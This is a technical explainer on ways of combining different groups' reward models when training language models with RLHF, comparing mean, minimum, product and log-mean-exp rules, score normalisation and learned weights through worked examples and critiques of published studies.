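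The drawback of the minimum rule is that it ignores gains to every group except the one that gives the lowest score. It assigns the same reward to B, which the groups score at 0.6 and 0.5, as to a response they score at 0.99 and 0.5, and a higher reward to a response that both score at 0.51. A group whose model gives low scores to everything can determine the reward for almost every response, so people have a reason to exaggerate their dislikes.

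Errors in the reward models also matter more under this rule. Suppose all the groups would give a response the same score, but each model's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$. The expected minimum is then $0.56s$ too low with two groups, $1.5s$ with ten and $2.2s$ with fifty. The lowest score tends to come from the model with the largest errors, which is usually the one with the least data. With many small groups, training may therefore fit the policy to errors in the reward models instead of improving its responses for the group that is actually worst off.

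The rule also assumes that higher scores are better. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* prints two of its rewards as distances between a model's answer and a group's opinions. Lower is better for a distance, so the minimum belongs to the best-served group. In their later work on APPA, Srewa and colleagues subtract the distance from 1 so that higher is better.

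### The product

The third approach multiplies the scores. With $G$ groups, it is usual to take the $G$-th root, which leaves the ranking unchanged:

$$R(x,y) = \Big(\prod_u r_u(x,y)\Big)^{1/G}$$

Economists call this Nash welfare, after John Nash's work on bargaining. It treats equal percentage changes as equally important. Moving from A to B cuts the majority's score by a third but multiplies the minority's by five, so the product rises. Zhong and colleagues present Nash welfare as a balance between total welfare and equality. A low score for one group lowers the product, but the other groups' gains still count. Doubling all of one group's scores doubles the product for every response, so it can't change which response ranks first.

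The product rule requires positive scores, but a reward model's scores are often negative. A developer can add a constant to every score to make them positive, but this can change the winner. Suppose the minority scored A at 0.25 instead of 0.1. The product for A would be 0.225, still below the 0.30 for B. After adding 2 to every score, A has 2.9 × 2.25 = 6.525 and B has 2.6 × 2.5 = 6.5, so A wins. The larger the constant is compared with the differences between scores, the more closely the product's ranking matches that of the equal-weight mean.

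Zhong and colleagues add a constant large enough to keep every reward positive. They acknowledge that a different constant could lead to a different policy, so their guarantees hold only for the constant they fixed. Nash's original version avoids an arbitrary constant by measuring how much each side gains compared with reaching no agreement. Park and colleagues describe a version that subtracts each group's minimum reward, but a language model can always write a worse response, so someone would have to decide what counts as the minimum.

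The product also depends on how the developer divides people into groups. If the developer splits the majority into four identical groups, A scores $0.9^4 \times 0.1 = 0.0656$ and B scores $0.6^4 \times 0.5 = 0.0648$, so A narrowly wins.

### The log-mean-exp family

A developer who finds the mean too harsh on minorities and the minimum too harsh on everyone else may want something in between. Park and colleagues propose a family of rules with one adjustable number, $\alpha$:

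$$R_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\right)$$

This formula would divide by zero at $\alpha = 0$, so they define the rule there as the ordinary mean, which is its limit as $\alpha$ approaches 0. The rule approaches the minimum as $\alpha$ goes to minus infinity and the maximum as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. The next table applies the rule to the example, with one score for the majority and one for the minority.

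| $\alpha$ | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ (minimum) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | B |
| −10 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.27 | B |
| −1 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.46 | B |
| 0 (mean) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | B |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 | A |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.73 | A |
| ∞ (maximum) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | A |

To see how the formula works, consider what happens when one group's score rises slightly. The combined reward rises by that amount times a weight:

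$$w_i = \frac{e^{\alpha r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha r_j}}$$

The weights add up to 1, and a negative $\alpha$ gives more weight to groups with lower scores. For response A at $\alpha = -1$, the minority's weight is 0.69 and the majority's is 0.31. At $\alpha = -10$, the minority's weight is above 0.999. A positive $\alpha$ favours whichever group is happiest with the response, which is why A wins at $\alpha = 1$ even though B has the higher mean. A developer who wants to protect a minority would therefore keep $\alpha$ below zero.

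The right size for $\alpha$ depends on the scale of the scores and the number of groups. Doubling every score has the same effect on the ranking as doubling $\alpha$, so $\alpha = -1$ gives a combined reward close to the mean when scores run from 0 to 1 and close to the minimum when they run from 0 to 100. For negative $\alpha$, the combined reward can exceed the minimum by up to $\log(N)/|\alpha|$, where $N$ is the number of groups. With $\alpha = -10$, this limit is 0.07 for two groups and 0.39 for 50. Lowering it to 0.07 for 50 groups would require an $\alpha$ of about −56.

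Whether a given value of $\alpha$ protects a minority can also depend on whether $N$ counts people or groups. Park and colleagues write the formula with one reward model per person, so $\alpha = 0$ gives the population-weighted mean. Srewa and colleagues apply it with one reward per group, so $\alpha = 0$ gives the equal-weight mean. (Their own method replaces the single $\alpha$ with group weights that change during training.) In the example, B wins with one model per group whenever $\alpha$ is below about 0.64. With one model per person, and four people in the majority for each person in the minority, B wins only when $\alpha$ is below about −2.4.

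Zhong and colleagues use a related family, the power means:

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Here $v_m$ is the value to party $m$. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives the mean, the limit as $\alpha$ approaches 0 gives the product rule, and the limit as $\alpha$ approaches minus infinity gives the minimum. Putting the logarithms of the scores into the formula of Park and colleagues gives the logarithm of the power mean.

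Park and colleagues tested their family of rules by fitting three reward models to ratings of the accuracy, coverage and coherence of Reddit summaries. They combined the models with five values of $\alpha$ and printed sample summaries. The experiment provides little evidence about groups of people, because the three rewards represent qualities of a summary and the samples don't show whether any group was better served.

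### What the axioms require

Park and colleagues justify their family with six axioms from social choice theory, which are conditions that a reasonable rule ought to meet.

- **Monotonicity.** If one group's score rises and no other score changes, the response becomes better.
- **Symmetry.** Swapping the groups' scores makes no difference, because only the scores matter and not who gave them.
- **Continuity.** A tiny change in the scores can't cause a jump in the overall judgement.
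- **Independence of unconcerned agents.** If a group scores two responses equally, the level of that score has no effect on which of the two is better.
- **Translation independence.** Adding constants to the scores leaves the ranking of responses unchanged.
- **The Pigou-Dalton principle.** Moving some reward from a better-off group to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, is an improvement.

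The minimum violates three of these, although it is a limit of the family. It violates monotonicity because raising the majority's score for B from 0.6 to 0.99 changes nothing. It also violates independence of unconcerned agents. If a third group scores both A and B at 0.7, B wins, but if it scores both at 0.05, the minimum is 0.05 for both and the minority's strong preference for B has no effect. With three or more groups, the minimum also violates the Pigou-Dalton principle, because a transfer between two groups that are both above the worst-off one leaves it unchanged. Leximin, a variant that compares the second-lowest scores when the lowest are equal, then the third-lowest, and so on, satisfies all three, but it violates continuity and no single number can represent it.

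Park and colleagues state that the formulas in their family, and others that always rank responses the same way, are the only ones that meet all six axioms. But the family meets one of these axioms, the Pigou-Dalton principle, only when $\alpha$ is negative. At $\alpha = 0$ a transfer doesn't change the reward, and at $\alpha = 1$ the formula gives A, with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, a reward of 0.58, but gives only 0.50 to a response that both groups score at 0.5.

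Translation independence also needs a restriction. As printed, the axiom allows a different constant to be added to each group's scores, and only the mean satisfies it in that form. For example, adding 1 to the minority's scores alone raises the minimum of A from 0.1 to 0.9 and the minimum of B from 0.5 to 0.6, so the winner under the minimum changes from B to A. The other rules in the family satisfy the axiom only if the same constant is added to every group's scores. With that restriction, the rules with a finite negative $\alpha$ meet all six axioms. No rule in the family meets all six as printed, because the mean fails the Pigou-Dalton principle.

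The difference matters in practice because the Bradley-Terry model determines each group's scores only up to an added constant, which can differ between groups. For any rule in the family except the mean, the ranking is meaningless until someone fixes the groups' zero points. The power means replace translation independence with scale independence, which means that multiplying every group's scores by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. Scale independence suits scores with a natural zero, which learned rewards don't have.

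### Combining per response or per policy

All the rules so far combine the groups' scores for a single response. A developer can instead average each group's scores over everything the policy writes, then apply the rule to the averages. Leaving out the KL penalty, the two objectives are

$$\text{per response:}\quad \max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(r_1,\dots,r_G)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{per policy:}\quad \max_\pi\; R\big(\mathbb{E}[r_1],\dots,\mathbb{E}[r_G]\big)$$

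The two are identical for either mean, but for the minimum they can lead to quite different policies. Suppose response A now gives the two groups scores of 1 and 0, B gives them 0.4 each, and C gives them 0 and 1. The minimum per response is 0 for A and C and 0.4 for B, so the best policy under the per-response minimum always writes B. But a policy that writes A half the time and C half the time gives each group 0.5 on average. The per-policy minimum is therefore higher for this mixture than for always writing B, while the per-response minimum gives the mixture a reward of 0, the lowest possible.

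The original example shows a milder version of this. Always writing B gives the groups average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. Writing B six times in seven and C once in seven gives both groups 0.54, so the per-policy minimum is higher when the policy occasionally writes C. In general, for the minimum, the geometric mean and the log-mean-exp rules with negative $\alpha$, the per-policy value of a mixture is never below its average per-response value.

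Which version is better depends on whether good answers can make up for bad ones. Someone who often asks a chatbot for jokes may be happy with a policy that suits them half the time. But a high average doesn't help a person who asks one question about a medicine and gets a bad answer, and the per-response minimum gives a stronger incentive to make every answer acceptable. Averages can also hide poor answers on particular topics. If a policy followed the majority on medical questions and the minority on cookery, both groups' averages over the developer's prompts could look fine, but the minority would be badly served if its members mostly asked medical questions.

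Park and colleagues, Srewa and colleagues, and *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* combine rewards per response, while Chakraborty and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues combine them per policy. Combining per response is easy to add to an existing training pipeline because the algorithm still receives one number for each response.

Zhong and colleagues restrict their analysis to deterministic policies, which always give the same response to the same prompt. With a single prompt, such a policy can't mix A and C, so it would have to give B. With many prompts, it could give A for half of them and C for the rest. Their algorithm scores each policy using the least favourable group rewards consistent with the data. A policy therefore scores lower for a group when the comparisons provide little evidence of what that group thinks of its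 responses.

The distinction helps explain a puzzling result. Srewa and colleagues trained three small language models to predict how different groups answer survey questions, using either the equal-weight mean or the minimum of the group scores as the reward. When the models ranked the possible answers, training on the minimum gave the worst-off group a higher score than training on the mean, for all three models on both datasets. When they predicted the share of people choosing each answer, training on the minimum sometimes gave the worst-off group a lower score. For example, on a survey of US demographic groups, the worst-off group scored 0.811 when Llama-3.2-3B trained on the minimum and 0.824 when it trained on the mean.

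The training reward was the lowest group reward on each question, whereas the reported score is the lowest of the groups' averages over all questions. If different groups come last on different questions, raising the training reward does not necessarily raise the reported score. Differences as small as 0.013 could also come from chance variation between training runs.

### How MaxMin-RLHF trains a policy

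MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, applies the minimum per policy. Its objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

The algorithm works as follows.

1. Fit one reward model per group, using the clustering method described earlier if the groups are unknown.
2. Estimate each group's average reward under the current policy.
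3. Find the group with the lowest average.
4. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, minus the KL penalty, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds.

Each update uses only one group's reward, but the group can change from round to round. In the original example, a policy that always writes B gives the minority a reward of 0.5 and the majority 0.6, so the next update makes C more likely to help the minority. Once the policy writes C more than one time in seven, the majority is worse off, and the updates use its reward instead. With small enough steps, the policy should stay close to the point where the two rewards are equal.

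The alternation acts like a weighted mean, with weights that depend on how often each group comes last. In the example, without the KL penalty, it balances at weights of three sevenths for the majority and four sevenths for the minority. B and C then tie at 0.54, so a policy gains no reward by moving from one to the other, while A scores 0.44. The population shares of 80% and 20% don't affect these weights.

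Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on the GPT-2 film reviews described earlier. Unlike the pooled policy, the MaxMin-RLHF policy generated reviews that were short as well as positive.

The larger test used Tulu2-7B and three pairs of opposed groups. The next table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the trained policy's answer beat the original Tulu2-7B's, first by one group's standard and then by the other's. At 10:1, the second group in each pair is the minority.

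| Groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Pooled, 1:1 | Pooled, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary / PhD level | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| Concise / informative | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

The fair comparison for MaxMin-RLHF is with the pooled model trained on equal groups, because its own group reward models came from training data with 30 users in each group. Against that model, it improves the second group's win rate by 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points and the first group's by between 0.8 and 1.9 points. Against the model pooled at 10:1, it improves the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points without lowering the majority's, but that pooled model was trained on far fewer minority users. The experiment doesn't show how MaxMin-RLHF would do with a real 10:1 split, where the minority's own reward model would be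 less accurate.

The test set also had only 50 prompts. If each prompt gives one independent verdict, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so most of these gains could easily be due to chance. MaxMin-RLHF beats the equal-groups model in all six comparisons, which is encouraging, but the comparisons are not independent because they share prompts and a judge.

GPT-4 both simulated the annotators and judged the answers. The results therefore show how well the method recovers preferences that GPT-4 was told to simulate, and are weaker evidence of how well the method would serve people.

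The win rates for the first pair are also odd because they add up to 117.5%, even though the two groups wanted opposite levels of difficulty. If the judge had considered only difficulty, an answer that won by one standard would have lost by the other, and the rates would have added up to about 100%. If both rates cover the same prompts, the MaxMin-RLHF answer won by both standards at least 17.5% of the time. Some of the improvement must therefore come from qualities that both simulated groups liked, or from the judge's general taste, rather than from a compromise between opposite demands.

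### Changing the rule after training

A developer may not know which rule to use until people have seen the policies that different rules produce. Shapira, Xiong and Singh point out in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* that exploring nonlinear rules takes a lot of compute, because each new setting normally requires another round of training.

Weighted means are easier to explore. Let $\pi_u$ be the best policy for group $u$ alone under the KL-penalised objective. The best policy for a mean with weights $w_u$ that add up to 1 is then

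$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \prod_u \pi_u(y \mid x)^{w_u}$$

A developer who has trained one policy per group can, in principle, change the weights without retraining, although multiplying the probabilities of whole responses is only approximate when a model writes one word at a time. Because weighted means are easy to work with, Shapira and colleagues propose projection optimisation, which breaks a nonlinear problem into a series of problems that each use a weighted mean. One version of the method combines the separate policies with almost no further training.

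They also propose preparing a small set of policies, chosen so that for any rule within a wide range, at least one policy is close to the best. People can then compare actual policies without first agreeing on a rule. In the original example, two policies would be enough for all the rules discussed here. One always writes A, which is best for the population-weighted mean and the maximum. The other always writes B, which is best for the equal-weight mean, the product and the per-response minimum. Always writing B also gives the worst-off group 0.50, close to the 0.54 that the best possible mixture would give it.

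## Putting the groups' scores on a common scale

The fixed rules compare one group's scores with another's, so a score of 0.7 has to mean the same thing for both groups. Training on comparisons doesn't guarantee this, because a group's comparisons show which responses its members prefer and how consistently, but not how satisfied the members are or how much the difference between responses matters to them.

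### What comparisons leave undetermined

Bradley-Terry predictions depend only on the gaps between rewards, so a developer could replace a group's reward model $r_u$ with

$$r_u'(x,y) = r_u(x,y) + C_u(x)$$

and every prediction would stay the same, whatever constant $C_u(x)$ the developer picked for each prompt. The constant could be 5 for a question about cookery and −20 for one about tax.

As the previous section showed, such constants can change which response has the highest minimum score across groups, but not which has the highest mean. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a paper on combining several reward models, points out that if the models have different constants, their minimum and median are "meaningless". MaxMin-RLHF compares averages over many prompts, so only one unknown constant per group remains, but it can still determine which group counts as worst off.

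*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares how eight public reward models score research abstracts from eight academic fields. Because the models use different scales, the paper divides each model's largest gap between fields by its average reward. This gives 263% for one model and −112% for another. But the zero point of each scale is arbitrary, and adding a constant to all of a model's scores would change these percentages without changing any of its preferences.

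The unit of the scores raises a different problem. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, explain that the Bradley-Terry model assumes a fixed amount of random noise in people's judgements. That noise is the unit of reward, but some groups choose more noisily than others. If $v_u$ is how much group $u$ really values a response and $\kappa_u$ is the size of its noise, the fitted rewards satisfy

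$$r_u(x,y_1) - r_u(x,y_2) = \frac{v_u(x,y_1) - v_u(x,y_2)}{\kappa_u}$$

The data determine only the ratio of how strongly a group cares to how noisily it chooses, so a group that cares twice as much produces the same comparisons as one that chooses with half the noise.

Noise can come from hurried annotators, unclear questions or disagreement within the group. Suppose a minority's members choose $y_1$ 90% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2. If clustering wrongly adds people who choose $y_1$ only 10% of the time, and they make up a fifth of the resulting group, the overall rate falls to 74% and the gap to 1.05. The minority then has less than half its former influence on a mean of the groups' rewards, although its members' preferences are as strong as before.

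People's consistency can also be correlated with their opinions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the most consistent annotators rated content as significantly more harmful than the least consistent ones did. A reward that gives consistent people more influence could therefore favour stricter standards.

### How a change of scale changes the winner

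In the example from the previous section, the majority scores responses A, B and C at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the minority scores them at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. The next table shows which response wins when only the minority's scale changes.

| Minority's scores | Population-weighted mean | Equal-weight mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | B | B | B |
| Plus 1 | A | B | A | A |
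| Times 10 | C | C | A | B |

After either change, the minority no longer has the lowest score for any response, so the minimum is always the majority's score. Multiplying by 10 also makes C, the minority's favourite, the highest-scoring response under both means. Inflated scores therefore give a group more influence under a mean and less under the minimum.

Scale matters much less with a single reward model than with a mean of several. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that stretching a linear reward doesn't change the set of policies that RLHF can reach, because a developer can compensate by adjusting the KL penalty. In a mean of several rewards, multiplying one group's scores by ten also multiplies its weight relative to the other groups by ten. For example, if a majority and a minority have equal weights and the minority's scores are stretched tenfold, the effective weights become 1/11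 for the majority and 10/11 for the minority.

### What each rule needs to compare

Economists have long argued about whether one person's utility can be compared with another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes two kinds of comparison. A comparison of levels asks whether one person is better off than another, and a comparison of units asks whether one person gains more than another loses. The combination rules differ in which of these comparisons they require.

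| Rule | What the groups' scores must have in common | Changes that leave the ranking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Either mean | The size of a gain or loss | Adding a different constant for each group |
| Minimum | The level of satisfaction | Applying the same increasing function to all groups' scores |
| Product | A meaningful zero for each group | Multiplying each group's scores by a different positive number |
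| Log-mean-exp, finite negative $\alpha$ | Both levels and sizes of gains | Adding the same constant for all groups |

Without comparisons between people, no rule for ranking three or more options can do all of the following for every possible set of preferences: rank the options consistently, follow unanimous preferences, avoid making one person a dictator, and rank any two options without regard to the others. This is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which Amartya Sen extended to numerical utilities. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider richer information about well-being the most promising way to avoid this result.

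A developer who wants to follow the groups when they all agree, without making one of them a dictator, must therefore either assume something about how the groups' scores compare or let the ranking of two responses depend on which other responses the policy wrote.

### Standardising each group's scores

Standardising takes the latter course. *DARC* (2026), a method for choosing among a model's candidate responses, does this separately for each prompt and reward model:

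$$z_u(x,y) = \frac{r_u(x,y) - m_u(x)}{s_u(x)}$$

Here $m_u(x)$ and $s_u(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores that reward model $u$ gives to the candidates. After standardising, B wins in the example under both the equal-weight mean and the minimum, and shifting or stretching the minority's scores no longer has any effect.

Standardising also removes real differences in how much each group cares. Suppose the minority hardly cares and scores A, B and C at 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, so its choice between any two is almost a coin toss. A, the majority's favourite, has the highest equal-weight mean on the original scores. Standardising turns the minority's scores into −1, 0 and 1, and B wins instead.

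The result also depends on which other responses are scored. If the policy adds a fourth response, D, to the original three, and the majority scores it at 0.6 and the minority at −3, the minority's standard deviation rises from 0.35 to 1.76. This brings the minority's rescaled scores for A, B and C closer together. Adding a response that the minority strongly dislikes therefore makes A, the majority's favourite, win under both the equal-weight mean and the minimum.

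*Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) proves a general version of this for a weighted sum of objectives, and the same algebra applies to groups. Standardising replaces the intended weights $w_u$ with

$$\tilde w_u = \frac{w_u/s_u}{\sum_j w_j/s_j}$$

Once D appears, equal weights become 86% for the majority and 14% for the minority. The standard deviations depend on what the policy writes, so the weights change during training without anyone choosing them.

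GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm described earlier, already standardises rewards within each prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) notes that it therefore never needs a scale shared by different prompts. But if the developer first combines the groups' scores by taking their minimum, GRPO standardises only the combined reward, after the groups' arbitrary levels have already been compared.

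*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, a philosophy article, proves that normalising scores separately for each decision produces cyclical recommendations. With two responses, standardising gives every group scores of 0.71 and −0.71 however strongly the group prefers one, so an equal-weight mean becomes a majority vote among groups. If three groups rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, the pairwise votes form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

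The article argues for normalising across all the decisions that someone might face, and says that equalising the variance is the best way to give everyone an equal say. A developer could adapt this by subtracting each group's mean score for the prompt, then dividing by one standard deviation per group, estimated from many prompts and a fixed set of responses. Each group would then keep more influence on the prompts it cares more about. This version still assumes that every group has the same amount at stake overall.

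Another option is to set each group's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. The article quotes Sen's objection that it is equally symmetrical to set the worst outcome to 0 and the sum of all the utilities to 1. We can't tell from preferences alone which of these is fair.

### Measuring from a reference response

A developer can instead choose a reference response $y^{\text{ref}}$ for each prompt and subtract its score:

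$$r_u(x,y) - r_u\big(x, y^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

This cancels the unknown constant $C_u(x)$, and a score of zero now means the response is as good as the reference. *Helping or Herding?* gets a similar effect during training by penalising the squared sum of the two rewards in each comparison. The penalty pulls the average score of the compared responses towards zero, so a typical response serves as the reference.

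Subtracting a reference response's score treats all groups as equally satisfied with that response, and this assumption can decide the result when the groups' scores are combined by taking the minimum. The reference scores zero for every group, so another response beats it only if every group prefers that response. In the example, whichever of A, B and C is the reference wins. If the reference comes from a model that already favours the majority, taking the minimum may preserve the majority's position instead of helping the worst-off group.

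Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, add a further step, the log-sigmoid transformation. Written for groups, their combined reward is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_u \log \sigma\Big(r_u(x,y) - r_u\big(x,y_u^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that a member of group $u$ prefers the response to the reference. Once a response is well above the reference, further improvement adds little to the transformed reward. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another does so 99.9% of the time. With a KL penalty strength of 1, training on the original reward multiplies the odds of the better response by about 10, but training on the transformed reward multiplies them by only 1.01.

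The transformation also makes it harder for one group's enthusiasm to cancel another's dislike. Suppose two groups each prefer one response to the reference 90% of the time, while one group prefers a second response to the reference 45% of the time and the other does so 99% of the time. The original rewards add up to the same total for both responses, but the transformed rewards favour the first by a factor of about 1.8 in the policy's odds.

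Wang and colleagues tested the method on helpfulness and harmlessness, not on groups of people. Their reference for harmlessness was a refusal such as "I can't answer that", and their reference for helpfulness was the 85th percentile of the scores of 64 sampled responses. A small PaLM 2 model trained on the sum of the transformed scores improved more on both qualities together than one trained on the sum of the raw scores, at every strength of the KL penalty they tried.

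Their derivation assumes that, for a given prompt and response, judgements of the different qualities are independent. If we replace the qualities with groups, the sum is the log probability that a panel with one randomly chosen member from each group would unanimously prefer the response to the reference. Choosing the members separately makes the independence assumption reasonable. But the developer also has to make the value judgement that such a panel's approval is the right goal, even when the groups differ greatly in size.

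The transformation doesn't solve the problem of units, because it is nearly linear for responses well below the reference. With B as the reference, the combined reward is highest for B in the original example, but highest for C after the minority's scores are multiplied by 10.

### Bounded scores and ranks

Bounding the scores stops any group from dominating the combined reward with extreme values. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) bounds scores when training coding agents. It standardises Bradley-Terry scores within each task, sets those near the average to zero, and passes the rest through the tanh function, which keeps them between −1 and 1.

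A bounded score barely distinguishes bad responses from terrible ones. Suppose a developer averages the groups' probabilities of preferring a response to the reference, without taking logarithms. The minority scores response P 3 units below the reference and Q 6 units below it. The majority scores P level with the reference and Q 0.2 above it. Q gets the higher average, although the minority would choose P over Q 95% of the time and the majority would choose Q only 55% of the time.

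Using ranks avoids the problem of scale, because shifting or stretching a group's scores doesn't change their order. In the example, the majority gives A 2 points, B 1 and C 0, and the minority gives A 0, B 1 and C 2. B still has the highest minimum, but all three tie on the equal-weight mean, because ranks don't show that both groups find B nearly as good as their favourite.

Adding near-copies of an answer can also change scores based on ranks. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that a language model may write the same answer in many slightly different ways. If the policy adds a near-copy of C that both groups rank just below C, the totals become 3 for A, 3 for B, 4 for C and 2 for the copy. C now wins, although neither group has changed how it ranks A, B and C.

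In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) rank whole policies instead. A policy's rank for each person is the share of all possible policies that the person likes less, so it doesn't depend on which responses are sampled from the policy. They prove that several voting rules based on these ranks are hard to compute. Their approach works on small decision problems but is impractical for language models, which have far too many possible policies.

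### Asking for absolute judgements

Developers can also collect the missing information directly. Fang and colleagues add labels, such as bad, normal or good, that record whether a response clears a low and a high quality threshold. They prove that two thresholds are enough to determine both a response's average reward and the variation around it, which comparisons alone can't do.

A developer could ask each group's members for such ratings and set the low threshold to 0 and the high one to 1 for every group. This would give all the groups the same zero and unit if "good" means the same thing in each group. It may not, since some people give praise more freely, and people used to poor answers may expect less. Fang and colleagues derived their labels from other reward models and language-model judges. Using such labels would hold every group to the same outside standard.

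### Evidence from training

No published test, even from 2025 or 2026, appears to compare ways of normalising group reward models before combining them and measure the effect on a minority. The nearest is *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, which standardises each reward using the past rewards of the user's own preference group. On a film recommendation task, this raised accuracy from 71.9% with ordinary GRPO to 75.7% and reduced the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 12.5 to 11.3 percentage points. Assigning users to groups at random removed the benefit.

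The accuracy gain was statistically significant, but the researchers report no significance test for the small change in the gap. Their policy also gives each user a personalised answer, so it never has to trade one group's score against another's. The policy was rewarded mostly for predicting the right film, which means the same thing for every group.

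## Weights that are learned or adjusted during training

Under a fixed rule, the developer decides how much each group counts. The developer could instead learn the weights from data, or keep adjusting them as the policy improves for some groups and lags for others. Whether learned weights help a minority depends mostly on what the developer trains them to predict.

### What a trained combiner learns

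Suppose a developer has a reward model for each group and trains a small network, the combiner, to turn the groups' scores into one reward. The obvious training data are the comparisons the developer already has. The combiner receives every group's score for both responses in a comparison, and the developer minimises the Bradley-Terry loss over the pooled comparisons of all groups.

This puts the majority back in charge. The scores show what each group would probably choose, but each training example records the choice of one person, and with an 80% majority that person belongs to the majority four times in five. Let $d_u$ be the amount by which group $u$'s model scores $y_1$ above $y_2$. If the group models are right, the best prediction is

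$$\sum_u \eta(u)\,\sigma(d_u)$$

which is the same share-weighted average that a pooled reward model learns. If the combiner is a weighted sum of the scores, it predicts $\sigma(\sum_u w_u d_u)$. For small gaps, $\sigma(d)$ is about $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{d}{4}$, so the two expressions match when $w_u = \eta(u)$. The combiner has then learned the population-weighted mean. For example, if the majority's gap is 1 and the minority's is −1, the majority's response wins 64% of pooled comparisons, which corresponds to a combined gap of 0.57. The population-weighted mean gives 0.6.

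A minority can get less weight than its share of the data, because a small group's reward model is usually less accurate and training gives noisier inputs smaller weights. If error accounts for half the variance in the minority's score gaps, and the groups' gaps are unrelated, a minority with 20% of the data gets a weight of about 10%. A larger network doesn't fix this, since it only fits the same average more closely.

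The combiner therefore needs a different loss. One option is a group-balanced loss, which divides the loss on each comparison by its group's share of the data so that every group contributes equally. The combiner then learns the equal-weight average of the groups' choice probabilities, which still depends on how the developer divided people into groups. Another option is to minimise the loss of whichever group the combiner predicts worst. If the majority always chooses $y_1$ and the minority always chooses $y_2$, the best prediction under this loss is a 50% chance of each response, whatever the groups' sizes, so the combined reward favours neither.

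The developer can also state a welfare function, such as the minimum or the product, and use its value as the training target. Zhong and colleagues argue that this separates the statistical task of learning preferences from the normative choice of how to combine them. But a network trained this way only imitates a formula the developer could have applied directly. To teach the network a rule that nobody has written down, the developer needs examples of collective decisions, in which someone considered the effects on every group and chose one option for all of them.

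### Learning the rule from decisions

Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, study how to infer a rule from such decisions. They assume that the decision maker ranks options by a power mean, as in the family of rules described earlier, but with a weight $w_i$ on the utility $u_i$ of each person affected:

$$M(u; w, p) = \Big(\sum_i w_i\, u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

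The exponent $p$ works like $\alpha$ in the earlier formula, so lower values protect the worst off more. The method estimates the weights and the exponent from the decision maker's choices between pairs of options, or from numerical ratings of how good each option is overall. It would also work with groups in place of people.

A single decision reveals little about the weights or the exponent, because different combinations of the two can explain it. Suppose response A gives the majority a reward of 0.9 and the minority 0.1, while response B gives them 0.6 and 0.5. A decision maker picks B. If the groups are weighted equally, this choice fits any exponent below about 1.3. If they are weighted by population, at 80% and 20%, it fits any exponent below about 0. The decision maker may be giving the minority extra weight or may be averse to bad outcomes for anyone, and more decisions are needed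 to tell which.

Pardeshi and colleagues prove that the number of pairwise decisions needed grows roughly in proportion to $\log d$ when the weights of $d$ people are known, and to $d \log d$ when they are not. This result is encouraging for a meta-reward model with a few groups, but the theorem assumes that the utilities are accurate.

Pardeshi and colleagues tested the method on data from a US non-profit that sends donated food to other organisations. Earlier research had estimated how much each of 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers and recipients, valued each possible destination. They used those estimates but simulated the decisions, with random weights and an exponent they chose. As the number of decisions rose and the noise fell, the estimated weights approached the true ones. The exponent was harder to recover from pairwise decisions when it was negative, possibly because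 changing a negative exponent has less effect on the predictions. A developer would most want precision for negative exponents, because they strongly protect the worst off.

The test shows that the method can recover a power mean when the decisions come from one, but not that human decision makers follow such a rule. A learned rule also reproduces the priorities of whoever made the decisions, so if a committee neglects a minority, a combiner learned from its decisions would too.

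### Weights that depend on the prompt

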